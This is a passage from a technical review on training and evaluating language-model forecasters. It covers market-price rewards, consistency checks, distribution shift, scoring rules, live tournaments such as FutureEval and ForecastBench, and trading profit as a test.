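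Wei and colleagues did not measure whether the lessons help on other questions, but Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that lessons written without knowing the outcome can help. They drew general advice from up to 262 stored forecasting attempts, using a judge that did not receive the answers. With this advice, their agent's Brier score improved from 0.135 to 0.122, and nearly all of the gain came from the first 186 attempts.

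A developer could go further and train a model's weights by scoring its early forecasts against its later ones, but the model could then get a perfect score by never changing its forecast.

#### Market prices

A prediction market gives a new probability every day, years before the outcome. In the merger example from the previous section, suppose the regulator will publish its notice next month, and the price will then move to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. A model that doesn't know which way the price will move should forecast 0.6 today. A Brier reward based on next month's price also has its highest expected value at 0.6, because that is the average of the two possible prices. The price is also a less noisy target than the final outcome, with a variance of 0.09 compared with 0.24.

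Levy used current prices instead. The training set was the 512 yes-or-no questions with the most trading on Polymarket. The reward was the log score a forecast would get on average if the market price were the true probability. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to match the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This comparison measures agreement with the market, so it doesn't show that the small model would be better at predicting outcomes.

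A model trained on current prices learns to imitate traders, while one trained on later prices must also anticipate what traders will find out. Both learn the market's mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training only on prices makes it hard to beat the market, and recommends combining prices with outcomes and giving less weight to markets with few participants. Like Mantic's reference forecasts, this combination moves the forecast that earns the most reward partway toward the price. If the model can look up the price, it can earn most of the reward by copying it. Prices may also be least reliable for distant events, since traders have little reason to lock up money for years to correct a small error.

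#### Logical consistency

Forecasts on related questions have to fit together, and a developer can check this on the day the model makes them. If a model gives one party a 50% chance of winning an election and gives 60% to the party not winning, the two numbers add up to 110%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues test ten such rules. They treat the forecasts as betting prices and measure the profit that somebody could make whatever happens. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

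−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. When p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, it is about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a check.

Among the forecasters tested, the more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including one for conditional forecasts, and weak for others. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts improved on those rules and did not generally improve on the others or in Brier score. Consistency seems to be a by-product of good forecasting, which makes it useful for comparing models but a poor target for training.

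The ten rules are easy to satisfy. Answering 0.5 to every question passes seven of them. A model can pass all ten by picking one detailed future, however unlikely, and assigning a probability of 1 to everything that happens in it and 0 to everything else.

### Questions that take years

In a clean backtest, a model with a knowledge cutoff 12 months ago can learn only from questions that took less than 12 months to resolve. Live questions don't remove this limit. If a developer asks a three-year question today and stores the evidence, a model released in three years will probably have been trained on text about most of those three years. Only today's model could learn from the outcome without hindsight, and by then few people would want to use it.

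Developers who want good forecasts for 2030 depend on skill carrying over from shorter questions, and there is little evidence that it does. In AlphaBet, training on several dates per event helped most when the outcome was more than two weeks away, but the events still lasted only weeks.

Other results suggest that short-range performance is a poor guide to long-range performance. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared 28 models on numerical forecasts at several horizons. At the shortest horizon, models with greater general capability made better forecasts (correlation 0.67). At the longest, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The more capable models raised the upper end of their forecasts to follow the recent trend, which badly hurt their scores when the trend broke. The interval almost reaches zero, so the strength of the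 reversal is uncertain, but the more capable models clearly lost their strong short-range advantage.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports a similar reversal. A trained 30-billion-parameter model beat GLM-5.3 on short horizons, 56.4 to 48.9, but lost on long ones, 52.3 to 57.4. Since these are two different models, the scores don't show how much training helped at each horizon.

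Neither consistency checks nor intermediate questions can yet replace the answers to long-range questions. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which can already reveal contradictions in a model's long-range forecasts. They found that consistency correlates with accuracy, but on questions that resolved within a few months. Intermediate questions provide earlier answers. For example, someone who wants to know whether a treaty will be in force by 2030 can ask whether a parliament will schedule a vote by March. But a model could predict each step well and still misjudge how often the steps lead to ratification.

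Researchers could directly test whether practice on short-horizon questions helps with long-horizon ones. They would train two copies of a model on equal numbers of questions, one copy on questions that resolve within a week and the other on questions that take six months, then compare them on later six-month questions. A model with a knowledge cutoff about 14 months old would be enough, since the training questions could resolve by the seventh month after the cutoff and the test questions by the fourteenth. For horizons of several years, researchers could run the same experiment on a model trained only on text from before 2000. Such a model would be a weak forecaster, but the comparison between the two copies would still be informative.

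## When the questions or the world change after training

Developers train a forecaster on past questions, but people use it on later ones, which may differ. Statisticians call this distribution shift. It has four common forms, which need different remedies.

After training, the model's knowledge gets older, and the share of questions that resolve yes goes up or down. People ask about other topics, or want a name or a number instead of a yes or no. The causes of events also change, so the same evidence points to a different outcome. For example, a government that used to back down from its tariff threats may start to carry them out. A widely read forecast can also change what people do.

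| What changes | How it shows in the scores |
|---|---|
| The model's knowledge gets older | The model gets gradually worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones; fresh news recovers part of the loss |
| The share of yes answers moves | Forecasts are too high or too low on average, but the AUC stays the same |
| The topics or formats change | The overall score moves, but the scores within each topic and format hold steady |
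| The causes of events change | Scores within a topic get worse even with fresh news, often on many related questions at once |

The Brier score alone can hide these problems. Suppose a forecaster always answers 0.4, and the share of yes answers falls from 40% to 20%. Its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.20, although its forecasts are now twice as high as they should be. The score improves because the questions have become easier, and a constant forecast of 0.2 would now score 0.16.

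### Correcting for a new share of yes answers

A calibrated forecast combines two things: how often questions resolve yes in general, and what the evidence adds on this question. If only the general rate changes, a developer can replace the old rate with the new one without retraining the model. The calculation uses odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If the yes rate was b₁ in training and is b₂ now, then

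new odds = old odds × [b₂/(1 − b₂)] / [b₁/(1 − b₁)].

For a change from 40% to 20%, the multiplier is 0.25/0.667 = 0.375. A forecast of 0.5 has odds of 1, so its new odds are 0.375 and the corrected forecast is 0.375/1.375, or 0.27. A forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.77, and 0.1 becomes 0.04. Leaving the 0.5 uncorrected would worsen the expected Brier score on that question by about 0.05.

A good estimate of the base rate, the share of questions that resolve yes, can add many points to a forecaster's score. In the test from Mantic's post for Thinking Machines, which used a 2025 Metaculus tournament, always forecasting the previous tournament's yes rate of 18.8% scored 22.3 points. The score on each question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened, so an average of 22.3 implies that about 22.6% of the new questions resolved yes. Always forecasting 22.6% would have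 scored 22.9, only 0.6 points more than the old rate. Always forecasting 40% would have scored 13.1, about 9 points less than the old rate, a larger difference than the 7 points Mantic's model gained from training.

The correction makes forecasts worse when the yes rate has moved because the mix of questions changed. Suppose 60% of the training questions have a true probability of 0.6 and the rest have 0.1, so 40% resolve yes overall. Later, only 20% of the questions are the more likely kind, and the overall yes rate falls to 20%. A model that recognizes the two kinds still correctly forecasts 0.6 and 0.1, but the formula would change these to 0.36 and 0.04. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, therefore treats these two kinds of change as separate hypotheses and tests the assumptions behind each correction. A forecasting team can check recently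 resolved questions, and if events given 50% still happen half the time, the forecasts need no correction.

The formula also assumes that the model was already well calibrated. In tests on classification tasks, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that recalibrating first and then estimating the new rates gave the lowest calibration error for most systems.

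Calibration errors can remain even with the right base rate. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that predicts partway through a task whether an AI agent will fail. Correcting for each agent's actual failure rate cut the overall calibration gap from 0.106 to 0.042, but the gap stayed above 0.10 for two agents. A forecaster would do worse, because it would have to estimate the new rate.

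### How fast forecasts get worse

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) made the first large measurement of how models' forecasting accuracy declines over time. Its benchmark, Daily Oracle, contains 31,510 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that language models wrote from news published between January 2020 and December 2024. When the tested models had no access to news, their average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice ones.

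Much of this decline occurs because the models could have read the answers to questions from before their cutoffs, but not to later ones. GPT-4, with a cutoff in April 2023, correctly answered 70.6% of the multiple-choice questions from 2021, 56.4% of those from 2023 and 51.6% of those from 2024. Its accuracy on these questions fell by an average of 4% a year before the cutoff and 19% a year after it. On true-or-false questions, though, its accuracy fell more slowly after the cutoff than before. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, which explains how Mixtral ended at 36% on questions where guessing would get 50%.

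Giving the models recent news raised their scores but did not stop the decline. Even when given the article that contained the answer, most models did worse on newer questions than on older ones. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the models' outdated internal representations. But answering from such an article doesn't require forecasting, so the later questions may have been harder or less clear. The models that wrote the questions also changed in October 2024, and wording can greatly affect results. In *Test of Time* (2025), a drop in scores after the cutoff appeared or vanished depending on how researchers turned the same material into questions.

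*FOReCAst* (2025) found no consistent decline with distance from the cutoff. Its tests included models as old as GPT-2, which may have had little forecasting skill to lose.

More recent results do point to a decline. Chandak and colleagues split their test questions by month and found that accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened from May to August 2025. Every question came with news up to a month before its resolution date, so the evidence was equally fresh throughout. The trained models declined too, but they outperformed their untrained versions in every month. May had only 94 questions and August had 47. With 47 questions, the standard error on accuracy is 6 or 7 percentage points, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The pattern fits the recency effect that Zhang and Stadie found in four of five leading models.

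A model's knowledge can end at different dates for different subjects. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests what models know about finance, month by month. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy dropped from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February. Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge fades more slowly, starting in October 2025, and the benchmark puts the model's overall limit at June 2026. By subject, the limit is March for the paths of market prices, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic policy. Such a model may need news about markets several months before it needs news about policy.

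A model may forecast worse when it is confidently wrong about past events than when it knows nothing about them. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four leading models about past prediction-market questions and compared the answers with the models' forecasts on similar ones. A model's squared error was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten most similar past questions whose outcome it misremembered, compared with recalling the outcome but getting some details wrong. The error was only 0.007 higher for each one it could not recall. This is a correlation, and part of the study measures error against market prices instead of outcomes. The result still suggests a risk for aging models, which may keep relying on facts that are no longer true.

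### New topics and new formats

A change of topics can move a score more than a change of model. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models without search on Polymarket questions from after mid-2025. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, beat a constant base-rate forecast by 0.024 to 0.033, and no newer version differed from its predecessor by more than 0.009. But Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. If it were tested only on these two topics, raising the share of sports questions from 20% to 60% would worsen its score by 0.033, which equals its whole lead over the base rate. Comparing scores topic by topic avoids this problem.

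Forecasting skill only partly transfers between question formats. Training on either free-text or yes-or-no questions helped little on the other format (see the section on training questions). Even when training on both, Chandak and colleagues had to put the formats in separate batches to get good results on yes-or-no questions. Their final model, trained mostly on free-text questions, became more consistent on most of the logical checks by Paleka and colleagues, but 46% worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1. Free-text training may be the reason, because the model never has to give the probability that something won't happen.

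The evidence is mixed on whether training on news questions helps with market questions. On 449 Metaculus questions from May to November 2025, the same model beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 but did clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120b. As described earlier, the same method made Ye and colleagues' search agent worse on market questions but better on FutureX. AlphaBet's training on Polymarket questions helped on both.

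For numerical questions, the best evidence of transfer is that Mantic's agent improved on questions from public platforms while training on questions generated from news. This shows transfer between sources of numerical questions. None of these studies trained a model on yes-or-no questions and tested it on numerical ones.

### Real change or missing answers?

A team checking for change has to rely on recent questions, many of which are still open. Early answers lean toward yes, as the previous section explained, so dropping the open questions makes the yes rate too high, while counting them as no makes it too low. In that section's example, 300 of 1,000 events happen within 30 days, but only 100 have happened by day 10. Counting the other 900 as no on that day gives a yes rate of 10% instead of 30%, so such events seem to have become much rarer.

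In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) study this second error in mortgages, patent applications, small-business loans and court cases. They group cases by starting date and define a group's maturity as the share of its eventual events that have already happened. In the example, maturity on day 10 is one third, and dividing 10% by one third gives the correct rate of 30%.

The error is especially harmful in programs that decide how much old data to keep. These programs compare recent results with older ones and drop the older ones when they differ. Recent groups always look different when their outcomes are incomplete, so the program ends up keeping only the newest group, which has the fewest outcomes. Yin and colleagues prove that more data makes this failure more certain. With large mortgage samples, the program's error in estimating the default rate rose to 90%, compared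 with 50% when the program weighted each group by its maturity.

Correcting for maturity also helped models that predict outcomes. In a preregistered replication by Yin and colleagues, the correction cut the error in predicted rates by 73% for small-business loans and 91% for court cases, compared with counting every open case as a "no", a naive method that is easy to beat.

The correction assumes that new events arrive as quickly as old ones did. In one example, events in a new group arrive 30% faster, but the group's seven-year rate is 10% lower. After two years, the corrected rate is 7% higher. This error is hard to detect from the new group's own data, because estimating both speed and rate would take 58 times as many cases as estimating the rate alone with the same precision.

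Questions of the form "Will this happen by June?" resemble loans that may default, since they can resolve yes at any time before the deadline. The method suits them if there are many similar questions with the same horizon. But Yin and colleagues had millions of cases of a few kinds, while a forecasting team may have several thousand questions about everything from ceasefires to product launches, with no common timing. The method also helps little with elections and other questions that resolve on a fixed day, because none of the outcomes is known before that day.

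Forecasting teams can often wait for the deadline, as recommended in the previous section. A team that can't wait can compare groups of questions at the same age. For example, it can compare the share of January's questions that resolved yes within ten days of being asked with the same share for February's. A clear difference means something changed, but the change may be in when events happen rather than in how many will happen.

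### Ways to keep a forecaster current

Giving the model fresh evidence is the best first step, because it needs no new answers and works immediately. In the Forecast-Dojo tests by Ye and colleagues, research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models, and forecasts improved most between dates when more new evidence had appeared. Chandak and colleagues found that retrieved news raised accuracy by 9% to 18%. But the monthly scores in their tests still declined, so news does not fully make up for an aging model.

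Recalibrating on recent answers takes little compute and can correct forecasts that are generally too high or too extreme. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers small, fast decision models, cites a finding that 50 recent examples can recover most of the lost calibration. For forecasting, 50 seems too few. If 10 of 50 questions resolve yes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%, and the odds formula would turn a forecast of 0.5 into anything from 0.13 to 0.40. With 500 answers and the same share of yes, the adjusted forecast would fall between about 0.23 and 0.32. Recalibration also can't restore an aging model's ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

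A team may notice a shift before any of the new questions resolve. One test in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) checked how often a model predicted each label, and it caught changes in the base rate that all the other detectors missed. A jump in a forecaster's average probability is a similar warning, but the forecasts may still be right, because the new questions may be about more likely events.

Retraining on a rolling window replaces old questions with recent ones. The evidence on whether this helps comes from tasks other than forecasting. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) fine-tuned a model to classify software vulnerabilities, using either examples from the latest year or the same number from all earlier years. The recent examples gave 2.6 percentage points higher accuracy on the following year. Pretraining on only the last five years of text usually helped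 on web pages and medical papers but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints.

A developer who trains a forecaster on a rolling window of questions can keep the same base model and add each question as it resolves, but the model's knowledge keeps getting older. A newer base model has more recent knowledge, but few training questions will have resolved since its cutoff.

One compromise is to give recent questions more weight while keeping some of the old ones. Thomas and colleagues recommend sampling old text less often instead of discarding it, but their experiments compare only a recent window with the full history. The latest yearly test was a good way to choose between those two, since whichever did better in it also did better the next year in 97% of cases. On web text, a test from five years earlier predicted the better option no better than chance.

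A team could give the model fresh news for every forecast and recalibrate whenever a few hundred new questions have passed their deadlines. The team would retrain less often, and replace the old version only if the new one does better on the most recent questions. *SHIFT-JEV* uses a similar rule, which worked well for a small model but was too cautious for a larger one, where the possible gains were smaller.

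### Why upheavals defeat all of these methods

Wars, financial crises and pandemics change the causes of many events at once. In the mortgage data, default rates changed tenfold around the 2008 housing crisis. Between 2006 and 2012, correcting for maturity cut prediction errors by only 18% to 42%, and the predicted rates were still too low. After 2012, the correction cut errors by more than half. Models trained only on loans with complete outcomes had a typical error of 78% during the crisis. Their error rose to 116% afterwards because their training data then included the crisis, which led them to predict far too many defaults.

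A rolling window can also misrepresent how often upheavals happen. If an upheaval comes about once a decade, roughly nine in ten one-year windows contain none, and the tenth makes upheavals look like a yearly event. Weighting recent questions more heavily shortens the effective history further. Recalibration has to wait until questions resolve, and a developer may learn little more from 500 answers about the same crisis than that one crisis happened. The model can learn from fresh news that a war has started, but it has practiced using news only in calmer times.

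Training can remove justified caution. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening in a normal year and a 50% chance in an upheaval, and there is a 5% chance of an upheaval. The best forecast is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 0.97. A model might start near that number because its original training text covers many past crises. If all its training questions come from one calm year, the reward will push the forecast up to 0.99.

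## Testing a trained forecaster on live questions

A forecaster that did well in a backtest may still fail on the questions people are asking now. Paleka and colleagues call a test on live questions the gold standard, but it can take months or years.

### Setting up the test

Before the test begins, the team freezes the forecaster, including the model's weights, the prompt, the search tools and the number of forecasts it combines. If a developer fixes a bug halfway through, the final score combines results from two different forecasters. Public tournaments are less strict. In FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments for AI forecasters (bots), developers may improve their bots during the season, so a good result partly reflects the developer's work during that time. Metaculus also ran 65 bots of its own in spring 2026 and left them unchanged throughout.

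The team also has to record every forecast before the answer exists. It can publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast file at that point and release the forecasts later. The hash is a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone changed a forecast.

The team has to decide in advance how to score missing forecasts. If it leaves unanswered questions out of the average, a forecaster can improve its score by not answering the hard ones. ForecastBench requires forecasts on 95% of the questions and treats each missing one as a forecast of 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Market prices on ForecastBench have an average Brier score of about 0.077, so a forecaster as good as the market scores about 0.17 worse on each question it leaves unanswered. Leaving 5% unanswered would worsen its average by nearly 0.009, which is as large as many real differences between forecasters.

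All forecasters should answer the same questions at the same time, so that none has more recent news than the others. In the spring FutureEval tournament, human professionals had three days for each question, and the bots made their forecasts in the last 90 minutes. Neither group could see the other's forecasts. The most important comparison for a trained forecaster is with the same model before forecasting training, using the same prompt and tools. A base-rate forecast and the crowd forecast from the same hour are also useful comparisons.

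Finally, the team waits for every deadline to pass before scoring the forecasts, because questions that resolve early tend to resolve yes, and scoring only those would favor forecasters who give high probabilities. ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after submission, when some questions are still open, so the ranking can change later.

### Scores for comparing forecasters

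Metaculus's baseline score is a rescaled log score that compares a forecast with a 50% guess, which scores 0. Mantic used this score for its first trained model.

The peer score compares a forecaster with the other participants. If p is the probability given to what happened, it is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's ln p and the average ln p of everyone else. With only two participants, it becomes the head-to-head score:

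100 × ln(p₁ / p₂)

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to an event that happens. Their baseline scores are 68 and 26, and the first forecaster's peer score is +29. On an easy question, both would have high baseline scores but peer scores near zero. The peer score is therefore better for ranking forecasters who answered the same questions, although the same forecasts earn more points against weaker opponents.

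ForecastBench can't rely on a peer score because its participants answer different questions, sometimes years apart. Instead, it subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For questions from prediction markets, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. If the price is 0.6 and the event happens, the difficulty is 0.16. A forecast of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.04, so its adjusted score is −0.12. A negative adjusted score means the forecast beat the market. Other questions come from data series such as stock prices and have no crowd forecast, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

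ForecastBench converts the result to an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not.

Index scores are only comparable if they are calculated on the same day. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that the human forecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in 2024. The conversion to the index uses the average difficulty of all market questions, which had risen by 37%.

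### When the forecaster can see the market price

The text of each ForecastBench market question includes a market price from ten days before the due date. A model can do well without any forecasting skill by repeating this price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. It then compared this score with those of ForecastBench's own test models, which answered the same questions both with and without seeing the price.

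| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Test models without the price | 51.5 |
| Test models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown in the question, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system (from the company Cassi) | 76.6 |

Seeing the price raised the test models' scores by more than 16 points, but they would have scored higher by copying it than by adjusting it. The models had no research tools, so the score of 51.5 doesn't show how well an AI agent can forecast without the price.

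Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The calculation uses the market price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news than the price the forecasters were shown, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, beat even this later price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Neither result would be significant after a correction for 527 comparisons, but other people had singled out these two forecasters before Dominus ran the tests, so a less strict threshold is reasonable.

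A forecaster's score without access to the market price shows how well it can work out a probability from other evidence. When the forecaster is also given the price, comparing its score with the score of the price itself shows whether it adds anything to what traders already know. When the agents in *Do Your Own Research* could look up the price, their forecasts all moved toward it.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still add information. Suppose the market price is typically 0.10 away from the true probability, the model's forecast is typically 0.15 away, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the two is then about √(0.10² + 0.15²)/2 ≈ 0.09 away, closer than the price alone. A team can therefore record the model's forecast without showing it the price, average the forecast with the price, and test whether the average beats the price. Averaging won't help if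 the model has only copied the price from elsewhere.

Removing the market price from a question does not fully hide it from the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues point out that people have been betting on some questions, and explaining their reasoning online, for years. A search agent can find these forecasts or an article that quotes them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to the system's explanation for the April 2026 decision, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If a forecaster got its number from the market, matching the market is weak evidence of skill.

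### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose that the difference in Brier score between two forecasters has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question. This is an assumption, and the real figure depends on how much the two disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

(2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 1,764 independent questions.

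The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take 441 questions, and detecting one of 0.005 would take more than 7,000.

Li and colleagues compared Claude models on resolved market questions and got results roughly in line with this. With about 1,500 questions, a difference of 0.009 between two versions of Claude Opus was significant, with the newer version doing worse, but differences of 0.003 and 0.004 between other Claude models were not.

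Testing both forecasters on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. If they answer different sets, and each forecaster's Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, detecting a difference of 0.01 between their average scores takes about 6,300 questions per forecaster.

The team needs more questions if some of them are related. If the questions come in groups of five about the same event, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the team needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many, or about 3,900. As in training, running the model several times on each question adds no new outcomes.

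### What live tests had found by late 2026

FutureEval offers the best comparison between bots and skilled human forecasters. Ten professionals forecast some of the bots' questions, and Metaculus compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus chose those bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not forecast, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team.

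| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | not given (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals, on a geometric average. By summer 2026, the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, or about 0.3%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction, so either team could have a real lead of several points.

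The bots' improvement since 2025 is much clearer than their exact position. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer, compared with nine in spring. But the ten best bots were a selected group, and Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

An average score can also obscure how often each team won and by how much. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) had only 99 shared questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have decided the result.

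#### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. During the summer Cup, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning it. By August 20, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, and in September the Hindustan Times reported the first AI victory. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

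Luck strongly affects the results of such a short contest. With the standard deviation assumed above, fifty questions can reliably detect a Brier difference only if it is about 0.06 or larger. Alexander found that only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and that one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches.

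Prizes for the top places can also reward gambling. Suppose ten of the fifty questions depend on one election with even odds. A forecaster who answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each. A gambler who answers all ten as if one side had already won scores either 0 on all of them or 1 on all of them. Over all fifty questions, the gambler's average score is 0.05 better half the time and 0.15 worse the other half. The gamble makes the expected score worse, but it gives a better chance of finishing first than honest forecasts do. Paleka and colleagues warn about this strategy for any forecasting benchmark that people try to top.

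#### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Harford reports that by autumn the best specialized systems had an overall index of 68.8 and the superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models scored just over 61.

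The human side of this comparison is weak. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions, which count for half of their overall score, had resolved by August 2026. Current AI systems answer different questions, so the result depends on the difficulty adjustment, which the institute says grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas at Good Judgment they discuss questions and revise their answers. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

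FutureEval is stronger evidence of near-parity because both teams answered the same questions at the same time and the professionals could discuss them. But its questions resolve within months, so near-parity may not extend to long-range forecasts.

### How much these forecasters owe to training

Most of the leading systems are general models inside a program that manages research, so their results provide little evidence about training on outcomes. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning. The winner of the spring FutureEval tournament also combined commercial models with several search services. In a survey of bot makers after that tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents all said they used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model.

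Some companies train their own models. Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July, told the institute that it combines models it has trained with commercial ones. Mantic had a bot on the spring FutureEval team, but that bot may not have used a model the company trained. In November, Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialized systems. That gap reflects better research programs as well as any training.

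To measure the effect of training, a developer would have to enter the same system twice, once with the trained model and once with the original. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, a leaderboard that runs different models with one fixed prompt. *FutureWorld* compared successive versions of its trained models on new questions, but only for one day. A larger test of this kind would show more about the effect of training than another contest between bots and people.

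### Trading profit as a test

Profit is an attractive test of a forecaster because a trader who copies the market price has no reason to trade, and so can't profit by copying. If a share that pays $1 after a yes costs m and the true probability of a yes is q, buying the share earns q − m on average, minus fees. However, profit depends on more than forecasting ability.

Suppose a model forecasts 0.70, the market price is 0.60 and the true probability is 0.62. The forecast is less accurate than the price, but buying a share still earns two cents on average before fees. A trader's profit also depends on which markets it bets on, how much it stakes and whether it reacts to news faster than others. Large trades may influence the event itself.

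One startup founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such a profit can come from a small advantage over the market, repeated over many bets. A trader who pays no fees can bet a fraction p of their money on yes and the rest on no, where p is their forecast. If the event happens, their money is multiplied by p/m, where m is the market's probability. The trader's head-to-head score against the market is 100 times the natural logarithm of this factor. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000, which corresponds to 1,095 points. Over 1,000 successive bets, an average lead of 1.1 points would be enough.

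If prices were fair, any strategy would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of a gain this large, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a single trader's success. But if 5,000 people tried, the chance that at least one would succeed could be as high as 9%. Traders who lose their money are also less likely to present their results at a conference. Still, the gain is good evidence that the AI had an advantage in the markets where it traded. The founder did not expect to repeat it, because the AI had already made most of the easy profits.

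Another founder told Alexander about beating the stock market by 25%. This is weaker evidence, because a gain of that size is much easier to achieve by luck.

A team that uses profit to test a forecaster should fix its trading rule in advance, use small, equal stakes, subtract fees and publish every trade. It should also report the forecasts on questions where it did not trade, because profit doesn't measure the accuracy of those forecasts.

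### Why backtests and live tests have disagreed

In live FutureEval tournaments from 2024 to mid-2025, professional forecasters led language models by 9 to 20 points. Several research teams had suggested by 2024, from backtests, that the models could rival human forecasters. Information from later web pages leaking into the backtests probably explains part of the disagreement, but may not explain all of it.

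Backtests also usually compare a model with the crowd on a forecasting platform, while FutureEval compares it with a team of professionals chosen for their forecasting records. A model that matches the crowd can still lose to the professionals.

Choosing the best of many versions inflates the backtest score even without leakage. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions, and each Brier score has an independent standard error of 0.01. The best version will look about 0.019 better than average by luck, and this advantage will disappear on new questions. Metaculus had a related problem when it optimized a GPT-4.1 prompt to agree with the crowd forecast. The new prompt agreed more closely than the original, but in the live fall 2025 tournament it averaged 2.8 points per question, compared with 4.7 for the original.

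Live forecasting also exposes faults that can go unnoticed when the evidence is prepared in advance. De Neufville notes that agents cannot always read web pages that people can. A model trained on saved articles never encounters this problem during training. If it has learned to rely on complete evidence, it may be overconfident when a search fails.

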